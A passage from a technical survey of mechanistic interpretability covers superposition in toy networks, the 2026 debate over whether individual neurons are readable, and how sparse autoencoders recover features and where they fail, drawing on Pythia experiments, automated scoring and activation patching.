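When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active, the network computes 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118 for each. ReLU turns this into zero, so the network misses both. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive, but its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, so it wrongly appears to be present.

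The network can instead store two features in perpendicular directions, return them perfectly, and always return zero for the other three. The table compares the two arrangements when active features have size 1 and all features are equally important. It gives the total squared error, averaged over every possible combination of active features.

| Active features | Error with the pentagon | Error with two perpendicular directions |
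|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The pentagon is much better with one active feature, slightly better with two, and worse with three or more. With all five active, the directions cancel out and h is zero. At 90% sparsity, about 80% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so the pentagon is much better overall. It is worse without sparsity because all five features are then always active.

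The failure with features 1 and 3 also affects any SAE trained on h. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so an input with both features at 1 produces the same h as feature 2 alone at 0.618. Even an SAE with the five correct directions would give both inputs the same code, so it would get at least one of them wrong. The L1 penalty would favour a single latent at 0.618 over two latents at 1. That is the better guess when features rarely occur together, but it is wrong here.

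Collisions this severe should be rarer in a large network. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a vector with thousands of entries can represent a great many features that overlap only slightly. These overlaps can still add up if too many features are active at once.

The arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they instead made that feature rare enough, the network dropped it and the other four formed two opposite pairs. The angles between directions can therefore reflect frequency as well as meaning.

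### From the toy to real networks

In the toy network, the features are the entries of x, because the researchers built the data that way. Nobody specifies the features of a real network in advance, so Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". The first, any function of the input, was too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature, while they thought of it as a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, a property that people can understand, would exclude properties that a network uses before people know about them, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold.

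"Toy Models of Superposition" settled on a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper called this slightly circular and warned against committing to any definition too early. The definition is also an awkward basis for claiming that latents are the features a network uses, because it defines one network's features by the neurons of a larger network that may not exist.

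"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed three remedies for superposition. Researchers could train networks that don't have it, find an overcomplete dictionary after training, or change networks so that such a dictionary is easier to find. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that sparse architectures had failed to remove polysemanticity. The search for a dictionary after training led to sparse autoencoders, which researchers first tried in December 2022, on data with known features.

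Elhage and colleagues showed in toy experiments that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the network has a ReLU. They also showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition. They conjectured that activation vectors in real networks break down into features that people can understand separately, that each feature has a direction, and that these networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

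The toy networks could not test these conjectures, because the design assumes that much of them is true. The inputs are sparse, h is a weighted sum of directions, and the network's only task is to return the features, so it has to use them. The result shows only that superposition is a good way to store sparse features if a network needs more of them than it has dimensions.

Recent evidence has weakened the conjecture that each feature has a direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's direction always stood for one feature and its length for that feature's intensity. Hewitt searched for vectors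 that behave this way, so they may be unlike the ones a model normally produces. But they show that later layers can respond to the same direction in very different ways, so interpreting a latent by steering with it may mislead.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best test of their toy models was whether the predictions fit what researchers observe about polysemantic neurons. The readability of neurons in real networks is therefore central evidence, and several groups disputed that evidence in late 2026.

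### The return to neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on the early InceptionV1 studies that introduced superposition to the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that those studies had misread the evidence. One of their main examples was a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could reassemble it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example.

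The essay attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to the model's architecture and to weak interpretability tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret, but the share rose to between 99% and 100% when Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture without changing the model size or training data.

Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, which is a more direct test of superposition. If networks represent unrelated things with the same neurons when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most mixed neurons. Instead, the smallest versions stayed readable and used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. The toy networks could not use broader categories in their main experiments, because their features occurred independently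 and did not fall into natural groups. The finding is also a problem for the definition Elhage and colleagues chose, since the properties that get their own neuron change with the size of the network.

For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

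The tools, the models and the standard for judging neurons have all changed since then. When a neuron acquires related uses as it develops, Cammarata counts them as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history is plausible, but a rater who saw only the final neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the rater includes.

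In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, whose measurements depend less on such judgments. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

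They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a vague description such as "about money" would rule out most random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that the method could have reversed. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

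*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

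The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The post examines, across 23 open models, how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Goodfire's own figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's method keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

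These counts show that a complete explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. That is a practical reason to want a shorter code, even if single neurons are readable.

Neither side has shown that superposition is absent from language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published two months before Cammarata's essay, still assumes that models use superposition and that neurons are polysemantic. It adds that even a perfect list of features would not make a model's weights easy to read, because features in different layers interact through a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features can therefore appear strongly connected even if they are never active together.

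That shared vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The case for SAEs is strongest there. The neurons in the 2026 studies belong to a part of each layer called the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and gives the individual axes a special role. The residual stream has no such function. As Elhage and colleagues explained, we could transform all its axes, reverse the transformation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore have no special reason to expect its single entries to be meaningful, so they have to look for directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition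 everywhere would create too much interference.

The argument that SAEs are justified because neurons are unreadable is now much weaker for SAEs trained on MLP activations. The neurons may be readable too, so readable latents are no longer enough to justify these SAEs. Neurons are also certainly part of the network's computation, while latents may not be. Trained methods can still be more useful for particular tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

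Neurons are also an alternative to SAEs in the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap found that this vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These vectors therefore form a dictionary for the part of the stream that the MLPs write. This dictionary needs no training, but its codes are much longer than an SAE's. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token across all its layers, while a typical SAE uses around 100 latents for one layer and leaves some of the vector unexplained.

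## Recovering known features from synthetic data, December 2022

To test whether an SAE can undo superposition, researchers need data whose features they already know. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), working at the AI safety company Conjecture, made such data for *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built vectors from directions they chose, trained an SAE on the vectors alone, and compared its dictionary with the original directions. Their interim report also included a first attempt on a small language model, which was much less successful.

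### Building the vectors

They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, which gave them twice as many features as dimensions. Each synthetic activation vector is a weighted sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₁₂f₅₁₂

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i. On average, about five of the 512 coefficients in a vector are nonzero, and each of those is a random number between 0 and 1.

In real text, some things are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. To imitate this, Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 correlated random numbers, one per feature, and turned each into a probability. They then lowered the probabilities steadily along the list, which made later features rarer, and rescaled them to keep the average at five active features. They used a separate random draw with each feature's probability to decide whether it was active. Some features were therefore more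 likely to be active together, but no two always were.

These data are favourable to an SAE because their features overlap little. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.06. When five features are active, projecting the vector onto the direction of an inactive feature typically gives a false signal of about 0.08, while the coefficient of an active feature averages 0.5. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found had a higher cosine similarity, 0.31.

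The experiment tested whether training finds the right directions when they exist. The existence claim was true by construction, since every vector was a sparse sum. The experiment could not test the use claim, because no network had computed the vectors and no later layer took them as input.

### Measuring recovery

The SAE had the basic ReLU and L1 design, with encoder weights separate from its dictionary. To score the dictionary, Sharkey and colleagues used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

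MMCS = (1/n) × the sum, over all n features, of maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

For each true direction fᵢ, we find its highest cosine similarity with any dictionary direction dⱼ, and then average these values. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The best match for the first feature is 0.8 and the best match for the second is 1, so the MMCS is 0.9. The order of the latents makes no difference. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.19 on the synthetic data.

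Because MMCS is an average, a score of 0.92 could mean that every feature has a match of 0.92, or that nine in ten have a perfect match and the rest have matches no better than chance. MMCS also ignores extra latents, including duplicates, as Sharkey and colleagues pointed out. It compares only directions, so an SAE could score 1 even if its activations were all too small.

### Recovery on the synthetic data

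The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. With 512 latents, it did so for any penalty coefficient α between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also did so with dictionaries up to about eight times too large, though the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

Sharkey and colleagues were slightly surprised by this result, because they had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions. This did happen when α was too low, so good reconstruction can't establish that a dictionary is correct, even when a correct one exists.

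Larger dictionaries needed a larger α, partly because the L1 term was divided by the number of latents, a choice that Sharkey later called "pretty silly". With α held at 0.1, making the dictionary eight times larger cut the penalty on each unit of activation to an eighth.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, replicated the result with public code and mentioned further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Sharkey and colleagues also found that an autoencoder trained to remove added noise recovered the directions, though only within a narrower range of settings, so the L1 penalty is not the only way to recover them on data like these.

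The theoretical support for this result was limited. Sharkey and colleagues cited a proof that minimising L1 can recover sparse combinations of features. But *Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders*, a later research report, notes that this proof covers much simpler problems, and its author knew of no proof that an L1 penalty solves the problem an SAE faces. An SAE must learn the dictionary and the codes together, which is harder than finding a sparse code for a given dictionary. Theorems about when the dictionary itself is unique became part of the debate over SAEs later.

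### Three checks without an answer key

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of a good dictionary that they could measure without knowing those features. They first tested three such signs on the synthetic data.

Dead latents, which are never active, are one sign of how many features the data contains. The SAEs trained on synthetic data had almost none when the dictionary had 512 latents or fewer. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. This suggests enlarging the dictionary until latents start to die and using that size as the estimate.

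Another sign is a plateau in the loss. As α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant and then jumped. The L1 norm also plateaued before falling to zero. The MMCS with the true features was high where the two plateaus coincided.

The last check uses MMCS to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Sharkey and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right. They expected that a dictionary that was too small would learn mixtures of features, and that one that was too large would learn the true features plus some dead latents. Agreement with larger dictionaries should then peak at the correct size, and they reported that it did.

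They allowed that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features. Those features would also appear in every larger dictionary, so agreement between dictionaries would be high even though most features were missing.

### The small transformer

Sharkey and colleagues then trained a transformer with six layers and 31 million parameters on Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions. They trained SAEs on its MLP activations and applied the three checks. The results of all three looked different from those on the synthetic data.

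Even the largest dictionaries, with more than 100,000 latents, had no dead latents. The loss had a flat region but no clear peak to indicate the right settings. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, which is direct evidence against the uniqueness claim, at least for these SAEs.

The report's most quoted number comes from the absence of dead latents. If latents die only once a dictionary has more of them than there are features, then this model had over 100,000 features, or about 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence "very weak, tentative" and said they were not at all confident in it. They added that, if the estimate were right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models.

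They offered several explanations for the mismatch:

- The dictionaries were still too small, or the SAEs had not finished training.
- Real activation vectors contain noise that the synthetic ones lacked.
- MLP activations are mostly positive, while the synthetic directions had negative entries too.
- Two features per dimension was too little superposition, or the frequencies and correlations were unrealistic.
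- The model's features have no consistent directions, and each is better described as a spread of directions.

Most of these are technical faults that better training or better synthetic data could fix. The last would be a problem for the whole approach, because an SAE gives each latent exactly one direction.

A follow-up in early 2023 supported the more ordinary explanations. In the slides *Minor sparse coding update*, posted that April, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used a much smaller transformer, with 16 residual dimensions and 64 MLP dimensions. They also changed the synthetic data to have eight features per dimension and a different pattern of frequencies. The plots for the two cases now looked much more alike, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suspected that the earlier SAEs had been severely undertrained. They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features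 (8 to 16 per MLP dimension), of which about 600 were easy to label.

This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because they changed the model and the synthetic data at the same time. Similar plots also show only that the SAEs behave similarly on the two kinds of data, not that the transformer has true directions like those in the synthetic data.

Sharkey and colleagues' labels for a random sample of 31 latents were also mixed. Some were clear, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr" and another for commas after numbers. They marked six latents as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and a few other labels combined things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

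Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming. Many people seemed to have read too much into the figure of 100,000 features, despite the warnings around it, and Sharkey regretted not leaving out the number, or the language-model results altogether.

### When the penalty favours combinations

The synthetic features were active more or less independently. Recovery can fail completely when features do not activate independently, even in a case small enough to work out by hand.

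Suppose that every input is either red or blue and either a triangle or a square. The network stores these four features along perpendicular directions of length one, so the activation vector for a red triangle is

x = red + triangle

An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs x exactly using two latents, each with an activation of 1, so its L1 is 2. Another SAE, also with four latents, has one for each combination: red triangle, red square, blue triangle and blue square. Its first latent has direction (red + triangle)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives it length one. This latent alone reconstructs x exactly with an activation of √2, so the L1 is about 1.41.

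The encoder can compute these activations. For the red-triangle latent, the row of weights can be √2 × (red + triangle) and the offset −√2. A red triangle gives a weighted sum of 2.83, which the offset reduces to 1.41. A red square or a blue triangle gives 1.41, which the offset reduces to zero. For a blue square, the result after the offset is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero.

Neither SAE has any reconstruction error, so the one with the combinations has the lower loss because its L1 is always smaller. Adjusting α can't change this, because α only scales the L1. In the example from Leask and colleagues, the combinations appeared only in a larger dictionary. Here both dictionaries have four latents, so choosing the right size wouldn't help either.

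The checks from 2022 would not detect the mistake. If training reached the lowest loss, every run would return the same four combinations, so the dictionaries would match perfectly. Their MMCS with the separate features would be only 0.71, but calculating that requires already knowing the features.

Demian Till (2024) wrote in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that a latent representing a combination of features may also take the place of a rare feature. Suppose that two features often occur together, a third is rare, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE could learn one latent for each feature, or it could learn latents for the first feature occurring alone, the second occurring alone, and the two occurring together, and miss the third feature. A comment under the post gives encoder weights that separate these three cases perfectly.

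If the features have perpendicular directions and activations of 1, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.59α each time the two occur together, which is about 0.06 at α = 0.1. Missing the rare feature when it occurs alone raises the loss from 0.1 to 1. We therefore estimate that replacing the rare feature's latent with one for the pair lowers the average loss if the pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as the rare feature. Such ratios are ordinary in language, where some words and topics are thousands of times more common than others. A larger dictionary would have room for the rare feature, but Till argued that it might use the extra latents for further combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions.

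*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the idea by training SAEs on one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The network had two dimensions and two pairs of features, modelled on colours and shapes. It stored the features in each pair as opposite directions, with the two pairs perpendicular to each other. When the two active features always had the same size, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which represent combinations of features. Only one of five runs learned any of the original directions.

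Surprisingly, the combinations became even clearer when the two sizes varied independently. In a plane, two diagonal latents can together rebuild any mixture of red and triangle, although a single latent for "red triangle" can't represent a strong red with a weak triangle. If both sizes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average L1 is 0.94 with the diagonal directions and 1 with the original ones.

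The authors then made three-quarters of the inputs contain only one feature. By the same calculation, the original directions now had the lower average L1, 0.63 against 0.77. The SAEs found them more often, but not reliably. This was a separate problem, because training sometimes missed the original directions even though they had the lower loss. The authors also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on latents with similar directions, but it did not help.

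Readers of the post objected that the SAE had not failed, because it is trained only on the vectors, and the same vectors could have come from features along the diagonals. One author agreed that, for the data in which both features had the same size, the true features were not the intended ones.

The objection is right about the data, but it makes the result more troubling for anyone who wants to know which features a network uses. If colours and shapes always occur together, the activation vectors alone can't show whether "red" or "red triangle" is the real variable, because that depends on the later layers. If a later layer responds to red regardless of shape, "red" is a feature the network uses, and the SAE has split it between two latents.

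Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the difficulty. *Sparse but Wrong* tested SAEs that instead fix the average number of active latents (L0), again on synthetic data with correlated features. When L0 was too low, the SAEs mixed correlated features, which improved their reconstructions. When it was too high, they learned other solutions that also mixed features. The paper concludes that L0 must be set precisely and that it is too low in most commonly used SAEs. This leaves much less room for error than in 2022, when penalties across a tenfold range worked.

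### Activations that are too small

The L1 penalty also distorts activations when the directions are correct. Imagine an SAE with a single latent that has to represent the number 2. If the latent's activation is x and α is 1, the loss is

(2 − x)² + x

The slope of this loss is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct answer, x = 2. A commenter came up with this example in response to Sharkey's retrospective. The commenter had previously thought that an L1 penalty was exactly what sparse reconstruction needed.

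The effect is called shrinkage or feature suppression. Statisticians know it from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out the general case. They divided the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so for one latent whose correct activation is g, the loss is

(g − a)²/d + αa

This is lowest at a = g − αd/2. Every activation shrinks by αd/2, and a feature whose activation is below that amount disappears from the code. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones.

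Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. With d = 512 and their α of 0.002, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.5 from each activation. In all layers but the last, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. They then retrained the decoder without the penalty, keeping the encoder fixed so that the same latents stayed active. This lowered the squared error by only about 9%, so most of the error had other causes, and it removed about 24% of the harm that the SAE's reconstructions did to the model's predictions. Shrinkage in the experiment also depended on a feature's frequency, although the formula predicts that it should not.

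Researchers can partly correct for shrinkage because it changes the size of a latent's activation but not what the latent represents. Retraining the decoder barely changed its directions, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the old ones. It is harder to repair a latent that has learned the wrong combination of features, such as "red triangle" instead of "red", because rescaling its activation doesn't change what it represents.

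Sharkey wrote the retrospective after two teams, including Cunningham and colleagues, had applied SAEs to language models. Sharkey expected the method to stay central to mechanistic interpretability for the foreseeable future, but thought that SAEs "probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features". SAEs find directions that can be separated in the activation vectors, but these are not necessarily the directions the network uses. Sharkey thought the learned directions were probably too fine-grained.

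## Sparse autoencoders on Pythia, September 2023

Sharkey and colleagues had only modest success with their own small transformers. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, a team that included Sharkey, reported better results on Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared their latents with other sets of directions, used the latents to edit a model's answers, and examined a few latents by hand. They also wrote the assumption about latents and features as an equation. They presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2024 with Huben listed first, so some later work cites it under Huben's name.

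### The assumption as an equation

The paper supposes that every activation vector x is a sum of unknown vectors:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

The vectors g are the "ground truth network features" described earlier, and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero. The goal is to find a dictionary that contains a close match for every g.

This goal doesn't require every latent to match a feature. A dictionary could fully meet it even if most of its latents matched nothing in the network, so meeting the goal would not justify calling a particular latent a feature.

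Cunningham and colleagues argued that training can reach the goal, citing mathematical results on the L1 penalty and the recovery of known directions from synthetic data. Neither concerns a language model, and the researchers had no list of Pythia's features to check the latents against.

They hoped the method would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. The guarantee would hold only if the list were complete.

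Their dictionaries were incomplete. When they replaced the activation vectors at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means about as much uncertainty about the next token as a choice among 25 equally likely ones. The reconstructions therefore lost information that the model uses, and the existence claim held only roughly.

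The results were worse for MLP activations, where many latents never became active. In some dictionaries, so few latents were ever active that they didn't outnumber the activation dimensions. The main experiments therefore use the residual stream.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

A dictionary has thousands of latents, which is too many for people to describe by hand. Cunningham and colleagues borrowed a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had developed at OpenAI for single neurons. For each latent, it works as follows:

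1. Run the language model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments on which the latent is most active. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask for a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give only the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to guess the activation on every token of ten other fragments. The latent is highly active on five of these, and the other five are random.
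4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict them. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the latents that activate most rarely have no score.

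"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reports results for the first five latents in a layer 1 dictionary. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so these five were not chosen for their good results.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
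| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The highest score went to a latent that looks polysemantic, since the number 5 has no obvious connection with personal names. A high score means that a description predicts the activations, but the description may list several unrelated things. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in activation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). For the "actions" latent, the correlation between guessed and actual activations was slightly negative.

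### The comparison with other directions

Low scores could still be higher than those of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per layer in the residual stream and 150 directions of each of four other kinds: single entries of the activation vector, random directions, principal components, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the data's distribution is as far as possible from a bell curve. A sparse feature's distribution should be far from a bell curve because the feature is usually zero and occasionally large.

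The latents had much higher average scores than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. At layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and at layer 5, the last in Pythia-70M, they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the latents there may be harder to describe, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Many latents in later layers are easiest to explain by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

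They also checked whether the comparison was fair. A latent's offset is nearly always negative, so the latent stays at zero when its signal is weak, whereas a principal component has a nonzero value on almost every token. When they allowed only the strongest principal or independent components to be active on each token, the gap narrowed only slightly. ICA was at a disadvantage because it ran on about 4 million residual stream vectors, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million.

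Mixing highly active and random fragments was a more serious problem. Suppose a direction has activations of 6, 10, 6 and 10 on a passage full of numbers and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on a random passage. Given the description "numbers", GPT-3.5 might guess 8 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation between the guesses and the activations would be 0.91, although the guesses explain none of the variation within either passage.

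Cunningham had run into this problem in an earlier post, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023). At layer 2 of the residual stream, latents scored no higher than single entries on the mixed fragments, but scored higher on the highly active and random fragments separately. Some entries stayed high throughout a passage, so a vague description was enough to pick out the passage. The September paper still used the mixture for its main results, because a small random sample rarely includes strong activations of a sparse latent. With random fragments alone, all the scores fell considerably, but the latents still scored higher, especially in the early layers.

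Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions had average interpretability scores similar to those of larger dictionaries, although they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. The interpretability of the latents is therefore not evidence for superposition.

These results support the modest claim that latents are easier to describe than the alternatives in most layers. They provide little evidence about whether the network uses those latents. OpenAI warned that its method describes when a neuron is active "without saying anything about its downstream effects". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

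The scores also might not reflect anything the network had learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of the study of random networks mentioned earlier, reports similar scores for trained and random versions of larger Pythia models. For Pythia-70M, however, random versions scored lower, which is some reassurance about the results here.

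### Swapping a name in Pythia-410M

Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification to test whether latents affect what a model does. In this task, a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues had explained how the small version of GPT-2 does this with 26 of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used a different model, Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions.

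They wrote a second version of each sentence with a different recipient, such as "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They ran the model on this target sentence and saved the activations of the latents at one layer. Then they ran it on the original sentence and changed the activation vector x at every token to

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Here cⱼ is the activation of latent j on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation on the target sentence, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the latents chosen for patching. If one latent falls from 3 to 0 between the original sentence and the target, and another rises from 0 to 2.5, patching both subtracts 3 times the first latent's direction from x and adds 2.5 times the second's.

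They measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the unpatched model's predictions on the target sentence. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Cunningham and colleagues chose which latents to patch by adapting ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The original algorithm works backwards from a model's output, removing one connection at a time. If removing a connection raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold, the algorithm leaves it out permanently. Cunningham and colleagues treated each latent as a separate contribution to the output and used the algorithm to rank the latents, averaging over 50 examples. Patching the next latent in the ranking usually brought the predictions closer to the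 target. They ranked the principal components separately in the same way.

At layer 11, patching latents reached a given KL divergence with fewer edits than patching principal components, and the edits were smaller in total. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

However, sparser dictionaries could not get as close to the target. Each activation vector x equals x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the error. Patching every latent replaces x̂ with the reconstruction for the target sentence but leaves the original e in place. The result is not quite the target's activation vector, and larger errors put it further off. Patching every principal component gives exactly the target vector, because principal components reconstruct the vector without error.

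Keeping the error e makes the edit easier to interpret. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that replacing x with a reconstruction mixes the effect of changing the latents with the damage from removing e.

The smaller number of edits is partly a direct result of sparsity. If 50 latents are active on a token in each sentence, at most 100 can differ between the sentences, while nearly all 1,024 principal components will differ at least slightly. A sparse dictionary therefore has an advantage over PCA in this comparison even if its directions don't match the network's features.

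The number of edits is weak evidence about which latents the network uses, as the coloured shapes from the previous section show. Changing a red triangle to a blue one takes two edits if colours and shapes have separate latents (turn off "red" and turn on "blue"), and also two if each combination has its own latent (turn off "red triangle" and turn on "blue triangle"). Both pairs of edits change the activation vector by exactly blue − red, so the later layers respond identically.

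### When a successful edit misleads

Patching can also change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this on the same task in GPT-2, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. This happens when a patched direction is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. The value along one direction differs between the sentences, but later layers don't use it. The other direction is dormant, meaning it could affect the answer but has the same value in both sentences.

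Suppose the ignored direction has a value of 0 in the original sentence and 2 in the target sentence, and the dormant direction has a value of 0 in both. Patching along the mixture raises both values to 1. The dormant direction now affects the later layers, although neither sentence activated it. The answer changes as expected, but the patched direction isn't a variable the model was using.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer by searching for one that changed the answer. They argued that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues patched the residual stream and learned their directions without using the task, so the illusion is less likely to explain their result.

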